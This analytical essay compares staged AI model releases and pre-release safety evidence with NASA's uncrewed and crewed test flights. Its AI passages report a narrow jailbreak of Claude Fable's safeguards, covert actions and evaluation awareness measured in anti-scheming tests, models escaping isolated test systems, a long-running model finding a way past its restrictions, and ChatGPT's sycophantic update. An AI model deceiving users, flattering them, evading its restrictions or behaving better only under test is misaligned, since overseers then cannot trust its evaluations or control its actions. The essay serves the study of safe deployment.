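GPT-2 looks feeble beside today's models, so OpenAI was probably more cautious than it needed to be. The lack of visible misuse is only weak evidence that it was too cautious, because staff were watching public forums and the public didn't have the full model for almost all of the nine months. A fairer criticism is that the staged release could work only while other developers chose not to release similar models first. Stability AI lost control of its staged release even sooner. In 2022, it let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted servers before releasing the weights,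 and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

By 2026 developers sometimes had direct evidence of danger before a release. On 7 April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

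Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. They would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic did not plan to release this version generally. It first wanted safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to test them on a less dangerous model.

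Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the restriction was reasonable. Others were more sceptical. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether the warnings were hype or marketing, in which people brought up GPT-2. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's fears in 2019 were forecasts, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched.

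By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone and called its safeguards robust enough. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the earlier statement may have been out of date. But outsiders had no published standard for checking whether the safeguards were ready.

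Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days so that staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

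Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. But researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government responded by banning foreign access to both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

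Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's jailbreak method more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic had not closed this gap before the original general release, despite thousands of hours of tests and two months of restricted use of the earlier Mythos model.

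Anthropic has kept the two kinds of access separate. In October 2026 it turned a limited preview into a permanent arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, who can apply for the level that suits their work.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the new version mainly to refuse fewer security requests, so users should not expect it to be much better at hacking.

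Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Vetted defenders could use it for more, such as writing code to confirm that a published flaw affected their own systems. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack live systems with the owner's permission. OpenAI required stronger identity checks and account security for the most permissive access, watched for misuse and collected feedback from partners. It expected to let in more people as it got better at checking who they were and what they were doing, but it did not say how much misuse would make it stop.

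According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. So while Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 50 organisations, anyone could use a nearly comparable model with safeguards.

The US government also wanted early access to such models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. An earlier draft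 had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The 30 days would therefore come before the limited preview, and the public might wait longer. Trump ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. The order added a step without setting a condition for passing it or a rule for what should happen if officials found something dangerous.

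Later that month, before the scheme was ready, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. The company suggested customers, and the government gave feedback on the names, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

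OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether they got in the way of normal work. It had already measured the models' most dangerous abilities and rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High, the level below Critical, for hacking risk and for biological and chemical risk. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the most capable version found flaws but could not turn them into a complete working attack by itself.

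During the preview, a testing centre in the Commerce Department examined the models further. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

It is hard to tell what the preview changed. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) quotes Altman describing a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that partners helped strengthen the safeguards but does not list the fixes. A larger model was already reviewing suspicious conversations when the preview began. In both announcements, OpenAI reported about 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on the safeguards. One feature OpenAI mentioned only in July lets people retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

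OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This comparison gives no information about the preview. After STS-1, outsiders could match NASA's repairs to particular faults. For example, NASA fitted stiffer struts after one had buckled.

OpenAI could object to making this kind of government access the "long-term default" and still believe in staged release, since it was already restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber by choice. It asked for "a repeatable process", which would let developers know in advance what they had to do before the next step.

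| Release | First users | What the developer watched | What might have stopped the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Everyone, but with the smallest version | Forums, readers' reactions, detection | Misuse or a partner's finding |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Flaws in the partners' software | Weak safeguards |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | Vetted defenders | Misuse, partners' feedback | Doubts about who was using it and for what |
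| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Customers whose names OpenAI had shared with the government | Misuse, and interference with normal work | Officials' objections or a serious weakness |

### Three reasons for holding a model back

Developers limit access to a new model so they can find its faults, give defenders a head start, or keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them. They often give all three reasons in one announcement, but only finding faults resembles flight testing.

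To find faults, a developer needs early users who do many different things with the model and report what goes wrong. It should widen access when the remaining faults seem rare and mild enough. But early users may be reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends letting a neutral board choose them, to cover more kinds of use and to protect those who share unflattering results. In 2026 an outside body helped choose the users of GPT-5.6, but officials were mainly trying to keep the model from criminals and hostile states.

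To give defenders a head start, early access should go to a different group, the people who maintain widely used software. Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws in their own code, which is evidence that the head start was useful but almost no evidence about whether the public could safely use Mythos. The number of flaws fixed would be a better measure of progress, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. The head start may also end before the patches are ready, since in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

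A developer that worries about attackers gives early access to partners it trusts, whereas nobody at NASA worried that Young and Crippen would use Columbia to attack someone. Because the developer chose these partners for being trustworthy, their good behaviour is no reason to expect the same from everyone else. Even if the preview goes well, the developer needs safeguards that work against attackers before it can lift the restriction. Anthropic released Fable with such safeguards and kept Mythos restricted.

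Giving a bank's security team early access may be an excellent way to give defenders a head start and a safe way to limit misuse. But developers will learn little from it about how a teenager might use the model late at night, or how a fraudster would.

### What a quiet preview can prove

Suppose a limited preview runs for 100,000 sessions and nothing serious happens. If the chance of a serious event in each session is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is

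(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing no events in *n* sessions is 5 per cent when the rate *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100,000 sessions without an event, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. If the rate were higher, there would have been at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event during the preview.

If the public then uses the model for 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 3,000 serious events a day. The true number might be zero, but the preview had too few sessions to distinguish zero from 3,000.

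| Quiet sessions in the preview | 95% upper limit on the rate | Daily events this would allow after release |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one event a day, the developer would need 300 million sessions without an event. That is three full days of public use, more than a small preview can provide. It would take three days however popular the model is, because the rate per session must be lower on a busier service to keep the limit at one event a day.

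The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every event. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles, and 100,000 sessions with no detected events would be compatible with up to 6,000 events a day after release.

The same rule applies to people who attack a model on purpose. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, so the 95 per cent upper limit is about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. Eight people working full time could put in 330 hours in about a week. The calculation assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers and that each hour gives the same chance of success, which is doubtful. Still, the result fits Anthropic's view that it could make jailbreaks slow and expensive but probably could not prevent them all.

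Vetted partners also behave differently from the public. If one public session in 1,000 comes from someone trying to cause harm, and one attempt in 50 succeeds, the public would cause 2,000 harmful events in 100 million sessions. Partners who never try to cause harm would cause none of these events, even in a preview lasting years.

The kind of product also affects what a company can learn from a preview. OpenAI's partners could use GPT-5.6 through its coding tool, Codex, or by connecting their own software to the model, but the preview did not include ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore learn little from the preview about how the model would respond to lonely or ill people using ChatGPT.

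### Why steps still help

A preview can still find frequent faults from a small number of sessions. Fable's classifiers interrupted up to about 5 per cent of sessions, some of them harmless. At 100 million sessions a day, a 5 per cent rate would interrupt 5 million. A developer could measure such a rate to within about 1.4 percentage points from 1,000 sessions, if they were typical of later use. A short preview was therefore well suited to OpenAI's question about whether safeguards got in the way of normal work, but not to its question about rare misuse.

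Developers can also find rarer faults without exposing everyone at once by making each step a moderate multiple of the one before. After *n* sessions without a serious event, a further *m* sessions should produce no more than about 3*m* ÷ *n* such events, at the same 95 per cent confidence. Going straight from 100,000 sessions to 100 million therefore risks about 3,000 serious events on the first day. If developers added stages of 1 million and 10 million sessions, each step would be tenfold and would risk about 30.

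Suppose the fault's true rate is 3 in 100,000 sessions. The preview has a 5 per cent chance of missing it, but the stage of 1 million sessions would almost certainly reveal it. If staff noticed the events and stopped at that stage, there would be about 30 at most. A rarer fault might get through that stage and appear in the next one. Widening access in steps answers much of the argument that only a wide release can reveal rare faults, because the developer can still reach a wide release, but gradually. NASA, by contrast, went straight from Enterprise's glides to Columbia's first orbital flight.

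OpenAI widened GPT-5.6's general release gradually, but over only 24 hours. Staff would have had to notice a fault within hours for these last steps to help, and OpenAI did not say whether it would pause if a measurement went above a set limit.

The intermediate groups could also be random samples of ordinary users. Such samples would resemble the public much more closely than vetted partners do, so they would be better for finding faults. But they would include some attackers, and a determined attacker could open many accounts and wait for one to get access.

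## The case for proving safety before anyone is exposed

Even a small random sample of ordinary users includes people a faulty model could harm. On a stricter view, the developer should show that a model is safe before anybody relies on it, and an independent reviewer should check the evidence. The nearest equivalent in spaceflight is to fly a new vehicle without a crew first, as NASA did with spacecraft before and after the shuttle.

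### Flying empty first

NASA had good reason to fly Mercury, Gemini and Apollo without people before it put anyone aboard, as it did. According to Davis, the first time John Glenn watched a test of the Atlas, the rocket that later took him to orbit, the test ended in disaster shortly after liftoff.

Proving safety first can cause delays. In January 1961 a Redstone rocket carrying a chimpanzee named Ham ran its engine too hard and used up its propellant early. Wernher von Braun's engineers corrected the fault and insisted on one more flight with nobody aboard, which went well on 24 March. Without that flight, Alan Shepard could probably have flown in March, before Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space on 12 April. Shepard flew on 5 May. Von Braun's team could not have known beforehand that the extra flight would find nothing wrong.

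The second uncrewed flight of the Saturn V Moon rocket, in April 1968, was much more useful. The rocket shook violently along its length, two of the five second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. NASA found the causes, tested its repairs on the ground and put three men on the next Saturn V, which took them around the Moon that December.

Uncrewed flights had also not revealed the danger that killed the first Apollo crew. Two Apollo capsules had flown empty before a fire broke out in another during a launch-pad rehearsal in January 1967, killing Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. Pure oxygen at high pressure filled the cabin, and the hatch opened too slowly for the crew to escape, which is a danger only when someone is inside.

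The two capsules that NASA later paid companies to develop had similarly mixed results. SpaceX's Crew Dragon flew to the International Space Station and back without a crew in March 2019, apparently in good order. The next month, the same capsule exploded on a test stand as engineers prepared to fire its escape engines. A leaking valve had let nitrogen tetroxide into the wrong pipe, and high-pressure helium then drove it into a titanium valve, which caught fire. SpaceX redesigned that part and flew its first crew in May 2020.

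Soon after Boeing's Starliner reached space in December 2019, it fired its thrusters as if it were at a different point in the mission, and used so much propellant that it could not reach the space station. Its clock was about 11 hours off because the software had read the time from the rocket too early in the countdown. The mistake led engineers to recheck the rest of the software while Starliner was in orbit. They found a second error, which might have made the discarded service module hit the capsule before re-entry, and corrected it a few hours before landing. Boeing had tested the software in segments instead of simulating the whole mission in one run.

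Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, said that astronauts aboard could have taken over and might well have reached the station. Crippen and Haise had made the same argument for a crew on the shuttle. The argument is plausible for the clock error, because the crew would have noticed the thrusters firing. But they could not have foreseen the second error, which engineers found only by reading the code.

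Boeing flew Starliner empty again in May 2022. It docked successfully, although two of its larger thrusters and two smaller ones failed on the way. NASA accepted Boeing's explanations and put Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on the next flight, in June 2024. Five of the 28 small thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Wilmore flew by hand while controllers restarted most of them, and Starliner docked. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the propellant, and NASA then decided to bring Starliner home empty. It landed safely that September. The two astronauts returned in a Crew Dragon the following March, nine months after launching for a planned stay of about a week.

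The uncrewed flight in 2022 had revealed problems with the thrusters, but engineers had not understood them well enough. NASA made a similar mistake with the shuttle's booster joints. Uncrewed flights protect later crews only if engineers find out why something failed before they put people aboard.

A safe flight, whether uncrewed or crewed like STS-1, is by itself very little evidence of how often the vehicle would fail. Engineers become confident in a vehicle after one or two flights mainly because the measurements agree with their predictions.

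### The crew NASA considered for its Moon rocket

In February 2017 NASA announced that it was studying whether to put astronauts on the first flight of the Space Launch System (SLS), a new rocket for sending the Orion capsule to the Moon. It had always planned to make that flight without a crew. Officials said the new Trump administration had asked for the study.

Davis's sources suggested two political motives. Without the change, no NASA astronaut would go beyond low Earth orbit in President Trump's first term, and an early crewed flight might protect SLS and Orion from cancellation. Matthew Hersch, a historian of technology at Harvard, called this "the kind of political pressure that gets people killed".

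The proposal was less reckless than STS-1. Most of the rocket's parts came from the shuttle, and all four main engines for the first flight had already been to space. Orion had made one short flight in 2014 and had an escape tower that could pull it away from a failing rocket. The upper stage was harder to judge. The one planned for the first flight had flown on another rocket but had not been designed to carry people. NASA was designing its replacement to carry people, but that stage had never flown, so waiting for the second flight would have put the crew on an untried stage anyway.

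In May 2017 NASA decided against a crew. Robert Lightfoot, the acting administrator, said that flying one was technically feasible but would add $600 million to $900 million to the cost and delay the launch into 2020. In the 1970s, John Yardley had used cost as an argument for putting a crew on the shuttle. In 2017 cost was an argument against a crew because Orion could already fly itself, and NASA would have had to pay extra to make it ready for people.

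Robert Crippen had by then told Davis that he liked the idea of an uncrewed first flight, and he took the same view of Starliner and Crew Dragon. In collectSPACE's *Shuttle test pilot Bob Crippen's advice for NASA's commercial crews* (2018), he said their makers would test them without people first, "and that's a good thing", and he approved of their thoroughly tested escape systems. His preference for a crew in 1981 was evidently specific to the shuttle, which needed a pilot and had no good means of escape.

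### What happened to Orion's heat shield

In November 2022, the first SLS launched Orion on Artemis I, a flight around the Moon and back. NASA's *Analysis Confirms Successful Artemis I Moon Mission, Reviews Continue* announced that the flight had "proved" the rocket and capsule ready for astronauts. This was premature, because the flight had damaged Orion's heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, a material that chars and slowly wears away, carrying heat with it. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*, cracks and pockets of gas had formed under the surface and blown out chunks of the char. NASA counted 103 damaged areas (Lausson 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*).

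Orion's 2014 flight had not revealed the problem. On that flight, the heat shield's Avcoat filled the cells of a honeycomb, but NASA later switched to solid blocks, which were easier to make. The 2014 success was therefore weak evidence about the new shield, much as a good record for one version of an AI model is weak evidence about the next.

NASA took nearly two years to explain the damage, concluding in December 2024 that parts of the Avcoat were not porous enough to let gas escape. On its way home, Orion had dipped into the atmosphere and risen again before its final descent. Between the two descents, the surface cooled enough for charring to slow, but gas kept forming inside, and the pressure cracked the material. The more porous parts of the shield had not lost char in the same way, which supported this explanation.

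The next capsule, for Artemis II, already had its heat shield attached. NASA kept the shield and changed the return path so that Orion would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracks. It did not test the new path with another empty capsule, so the four astronauts of Artemis II would be the first to fly it. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, engineers instead heated samples with hot gas in California and with lasers in Ohio, ran wind tunnel tests, measured how easily gas passed through the material and examined pieces of the recovered shield.

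Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields, argued publicly against flying Orion's heat shield with a crew. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, spent half a day reviewing the findings with outside experts in January 2026 and then declared "full confidence" in the shield.

The Artemis II crew came home safely that year. In *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, the commander, Reid Wiseman, describes a little char loss near the edge of the shield and a base that looked "wonderful to us". NASA's first inspections found fewer and smaller char losses than on Artemis I, as expected from ground tests. In October, NASA (2026) said further analysis had confirmed this. Lausson reports a new count of nine damaged areas.

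Artemis I therefore served its purpose as an uncrewed test, because engineers found the fault with nobody at risk and had time to understand it. NASA said that astronauts aboard would have been safe, since the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, but nobody could have promised that before launch.

NASA's remedy was closer to its approach in 1981. NASA relied on ground tests and calculations, then used the crewed flight to confirm them. The low count on Artemis II is good evidence that NASA had found the right cause, but much weaker evidence about later missions, for which NASA plans to change the shield's design.

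### Evidence before an AI release

Under the strict view, an AI developer would have to evaluate a model, explain in writing why the results show that it is safe enough, and get someone else's approval before releasing it. In practice, developers routinely evaluate their models and have begun to write these explanations, but they mostly decide for themselves whether to release.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, requires tests for dangerous abilities during a model's development and before its release. If a model's abilities rate High on the company's scale, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

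During 2026 OpenAI began to ask for evidence earlier. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, the company had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, so that it could do smaller runs first and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it is released to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that models are trained without an internet connection. OpenAI set these rules itself and could change them, and it still judges its own evidence.

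### Safety cases

Other industries call this written argument a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers start with a claim, such as "staff can use this model for coding without serious harm", and divide it into smaller ones, for example that the model lacks some dangerous ability, or that a monitor would stop the model from using it. They must give evidence for each smaller claim and state their assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest part.

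A safety case might have helped NASA. According to Davis, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama were worried about the booster joints as early as 1977, four years before STS-1. A safety case for the flight would have had to give evidence that the joints would seal, and a reader could have asked at what temperatures anyone had tested them.

A safety case would probably have helped less with the foam. Before 2003 engineers saw foam as a cause of damaged tiles, so a safety case would have treated it that way. A safety case can cover only dangers that its writers or reviewers think of, which is also the main weakness of the risk estimates that Benjamin and colleagues studied. People who already believe a system is safe may also write a poor safety case. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case. In his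 official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that it had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with so many years of service must be safe.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are unlikely to soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Nuclear engineers can calculate how steel weakens with heat, but AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a larger model will do.

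### Approval by someone else

One weakness of a developer's own review is that the people who approve a release also profit from it. One remedy is to require government permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). It was one of three major proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law.

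In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) also favoured putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to assess and report the risks. An official who has a few weeks to decide whether to approve a finished model has to rely largely on tests, whereas a monitor who has been at the company for months may know which results worried the staff. NASA might have benefited from such a monitor in 1981, when managers thought the shuttle far safer than its engineers did.

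The state laws already enacted require less. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They can make a developer explain its tests, but they do not create a general system for approving releases. OpenAI supports part of the stricter approach. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

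Any approver would need a standard, and setting one is difficult. For example, before releasing GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026, OpenAI simulated how it would behave as a coding agent for the company's own staff and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it measured. The release may have been reasonable if the faults were rare and mild and the safeguards were good. But if a developer releases a model despite a worse result, without having said beforehand what result would stop the release, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed.

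The other difficulty is delay. NASA could spend two years on a heat shield because Orion had no other flights to make in the meantime. If an AI developer took that long to explain a fault in a model, nobody would still be using it, and competitors would have released several others. The risk of delay does not make an untested model any safer, so it is an argument for faster tests, and perhaps for rules that bind every developer equally.

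### Models that recognise a test

The case for proving safety before exposure assumes that a trial without users tests the same system that users will get. Whether that is true of a rocket depends mostly on its parts, but for an AI model it also depends on what the model infers about its situation.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine the case. Simple clues can give a test away, such as an invented company with three employees or a password left conveniently in a file. Training may also have rewarded the model for behaving well in such scenes. OpenAI's alignment researchers say evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests of model behaviour.

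For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers working with OpenAI built 26 tests for covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. They then trained two OpenAI models to reason from written rules against such behaviour, and counted how often each model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentioned a test before | Mentioned a test after |
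|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The researchers thought that part of the improvement probably came from greater awareness of being tested. Suppose that every additional case in which a model mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. Awareness would then explain 2.2 percentage points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions for o3, or about a sixth. For o4-mini it would explain 4.6 points of 8.4, more than half. So the training probably caused much of the fall in o3, but the evidence for o4-mini is less clear. Awareness could explain a larger share for both models, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

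Researchers can look inside a model for awareness of being tested that does not appear in its written output. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online discussion, quotes one of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to being in a test, then suppressed them while the model worked. When they suppressed one pattern, the model showed moderately more misaligned behaviour and made fewer remarks about tests. It then behaved worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did, but still better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

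Tampering with a model's internal activity might cause bad behaviour for other reasons, so Anthropic also suppressed random patterns, and this had much smaller effects. The experiment suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but not that it behaved well only because it was being tested.

Models also mistake real tasks for tests. A commenter on Williams and colleagues' study of simulated deployment pointed out that a model may suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it. Both also happen in real work. If a model acts carelessly when it thinks nothing is at stake, mistaking a real task for a test could do more harm than correctly recognizing a test in the laboratory.

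### Simulated workplaces

One answer is to make tests look like real use. OpenAI did this for chat by replaying conversations, and GPT-5.2 was about as likely to label a real conversation a test as a simulated one. Agents are harder to test this way because one task may involve hundreds of commands to other programs, and letting an untested model run those commands on live systems would create the risk that testing is meant to prevent.

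For its test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI started with 120,000 records of staff using agents based on GPT-5.4. A second language model simulated the tools. It had a copy of the code as it was at the time, the original record, a database of earlier commands and their results, and read-only access to some live sources. Without these resources, a judge trying to tell simulated records from real ones was fooled 11.6 per cent of the time. With them, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

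This is impressive, but a record can look real and still leave out the danger. According to OpenAI, its long-running model took about an hour to find a way past its restrictions. A half-hour test would have missed the problem. A longer test with simulated tools might have missed it too, because a language model simulating a secure system would not necessarily reproduce a flaw that nobody had noticed in the real one. Similarly, the shuttle simulators in Houston would not necessarily reproduce an unnoticed flaw in the shuttle.

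Testing on real systems exposes people to some of the risk that the test was meant to avoid. In 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, models escaped from their isolated systems and compromised parts of another company, Hugging Face. An uncrewed rocket can also fall on someone, which is why NASA launches over the sea.

### The automated orbiter and the tested model

John Yardley objected to an uncrewed shuttle partly because it would have been a special vehicle of little use afterwards. Critics of AI evaluation make a related objection, that a model in a laboratory isn't the system the public will use. They doubt that the test results apply to the released system, whereas Yardley's objection was about the test vehicle's later usefulness.

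Vehicles flown without crews often differ from those flown with them. Buran flew in 1988 without working life support, and Orion went round the Moon in 2022 without a complete life-support system, so Artemis II was the first real trial of that equipment. But the parts that did fly behaved as they would have with people aboard. Similarly, the air that pushed Columbia's nose sideways at Mach 24 would have done so without John Young aboard.

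A developer can test the exact AI model it will release, but the model may behave differently after release in response to different tools, users and safeguards. An uncrewed shuttle would have been a modified vehicle, though the same physics would have governed its flight.

How much this matters depends on the fault. Laboratory tests are good at finding faults such as wrong drug doses, because a model that lacks the correct information will probably get the doses wrong in a test as well as in use. Tests are less reliable for deception or for evading restrictions, which may depend on whether the model predicts that anyone is watching. Those are also the faults people would most like to rule out before exposing anyone.

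In *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that no single method is enough. It uses fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and use, and has testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Each method has shortcomings, but if a model recognised a fixed test, monitoring might still detect bad behaviour during its ordinary work.

### What an imperfect test is worth

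OpenAI rightly argues that developers need limited, closely watched use as well as tests, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Testing before release is still worthwhile, because even a test that misses many faults can keep a bad model from being released, provided that somebody acts when the model fails.

Suppose that one new model in five has a dangerous fault, and that a test wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound ones. The result then means different things depending on how many of the dangerous models the test catches:

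| Dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 3% | 82% |
| 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 10% | 19% | 33% |

The middle row resembles a test that many models recognize as a test. Passing it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 per cent to 12, which does not prove the model safe. Failing it raises the chance to 71 per cent, and few people would want to release the model without finding out why it failed. A pass on the poorest test is almost no evidence of safety, but a failure is still reason to investigate.

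A model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again, so repeating the test would add little. Developers gain more from a different kind of test. Repetition would help more if the misses were random, because a test that caught half the dangerous models would then catch seven out of eight in three tries.

Evaluation awareness can make a failure more informative, because a model that misbehaves in a scenario it has correctly identified as a test is unlikely to behave better when it thinks nobody is watching. The o3 model took covert actions in 13 per cent of test cases before its extra training, and researchers learned this without exposing any users.

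Tests built from real failures are probably the most useful. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that improving on them also led to safer behaviour in later use. This is better evidence that a test is useful than how realistic it is, because it links the score to later behaviour. In aviation, engineers similarly add a check after each accident that later aircraft must pass before they carry anyone.

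Such tests need a real failure first, so someone must already have been exposed to it. Like replayed conversations, they are least useful when a model has a new kind of ability, such as working alone for days, which is when the developer most needs proof that it is safe.

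## Whether faults are noticed in time and can be undone

Every set of tests misses some faults, which people then run into when they use the model. Close monitoring can make up for a missed fault only if someone notices it in time to act. Much of the disagreement about how to release AI models is about how often people notice faults in time.

A fault gets fixed only if a log or sensor records it and people notice it, understand its cause, and act. After STS-1, engineers recorded the buckled landing gear door, but John Young did not hear about it until the 1990s. A computer can save everything a model writes, so AI developers rarely have trouble recording faults, and most of their delays come in the later steps.

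### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that it supported delusions.

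The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the ratings and behavior of a small number of users who tried it suggested that they liked it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had not added a test for it to the pre-release checks. They chose to go by the users' approval rather than the experts' unease, and released the update.

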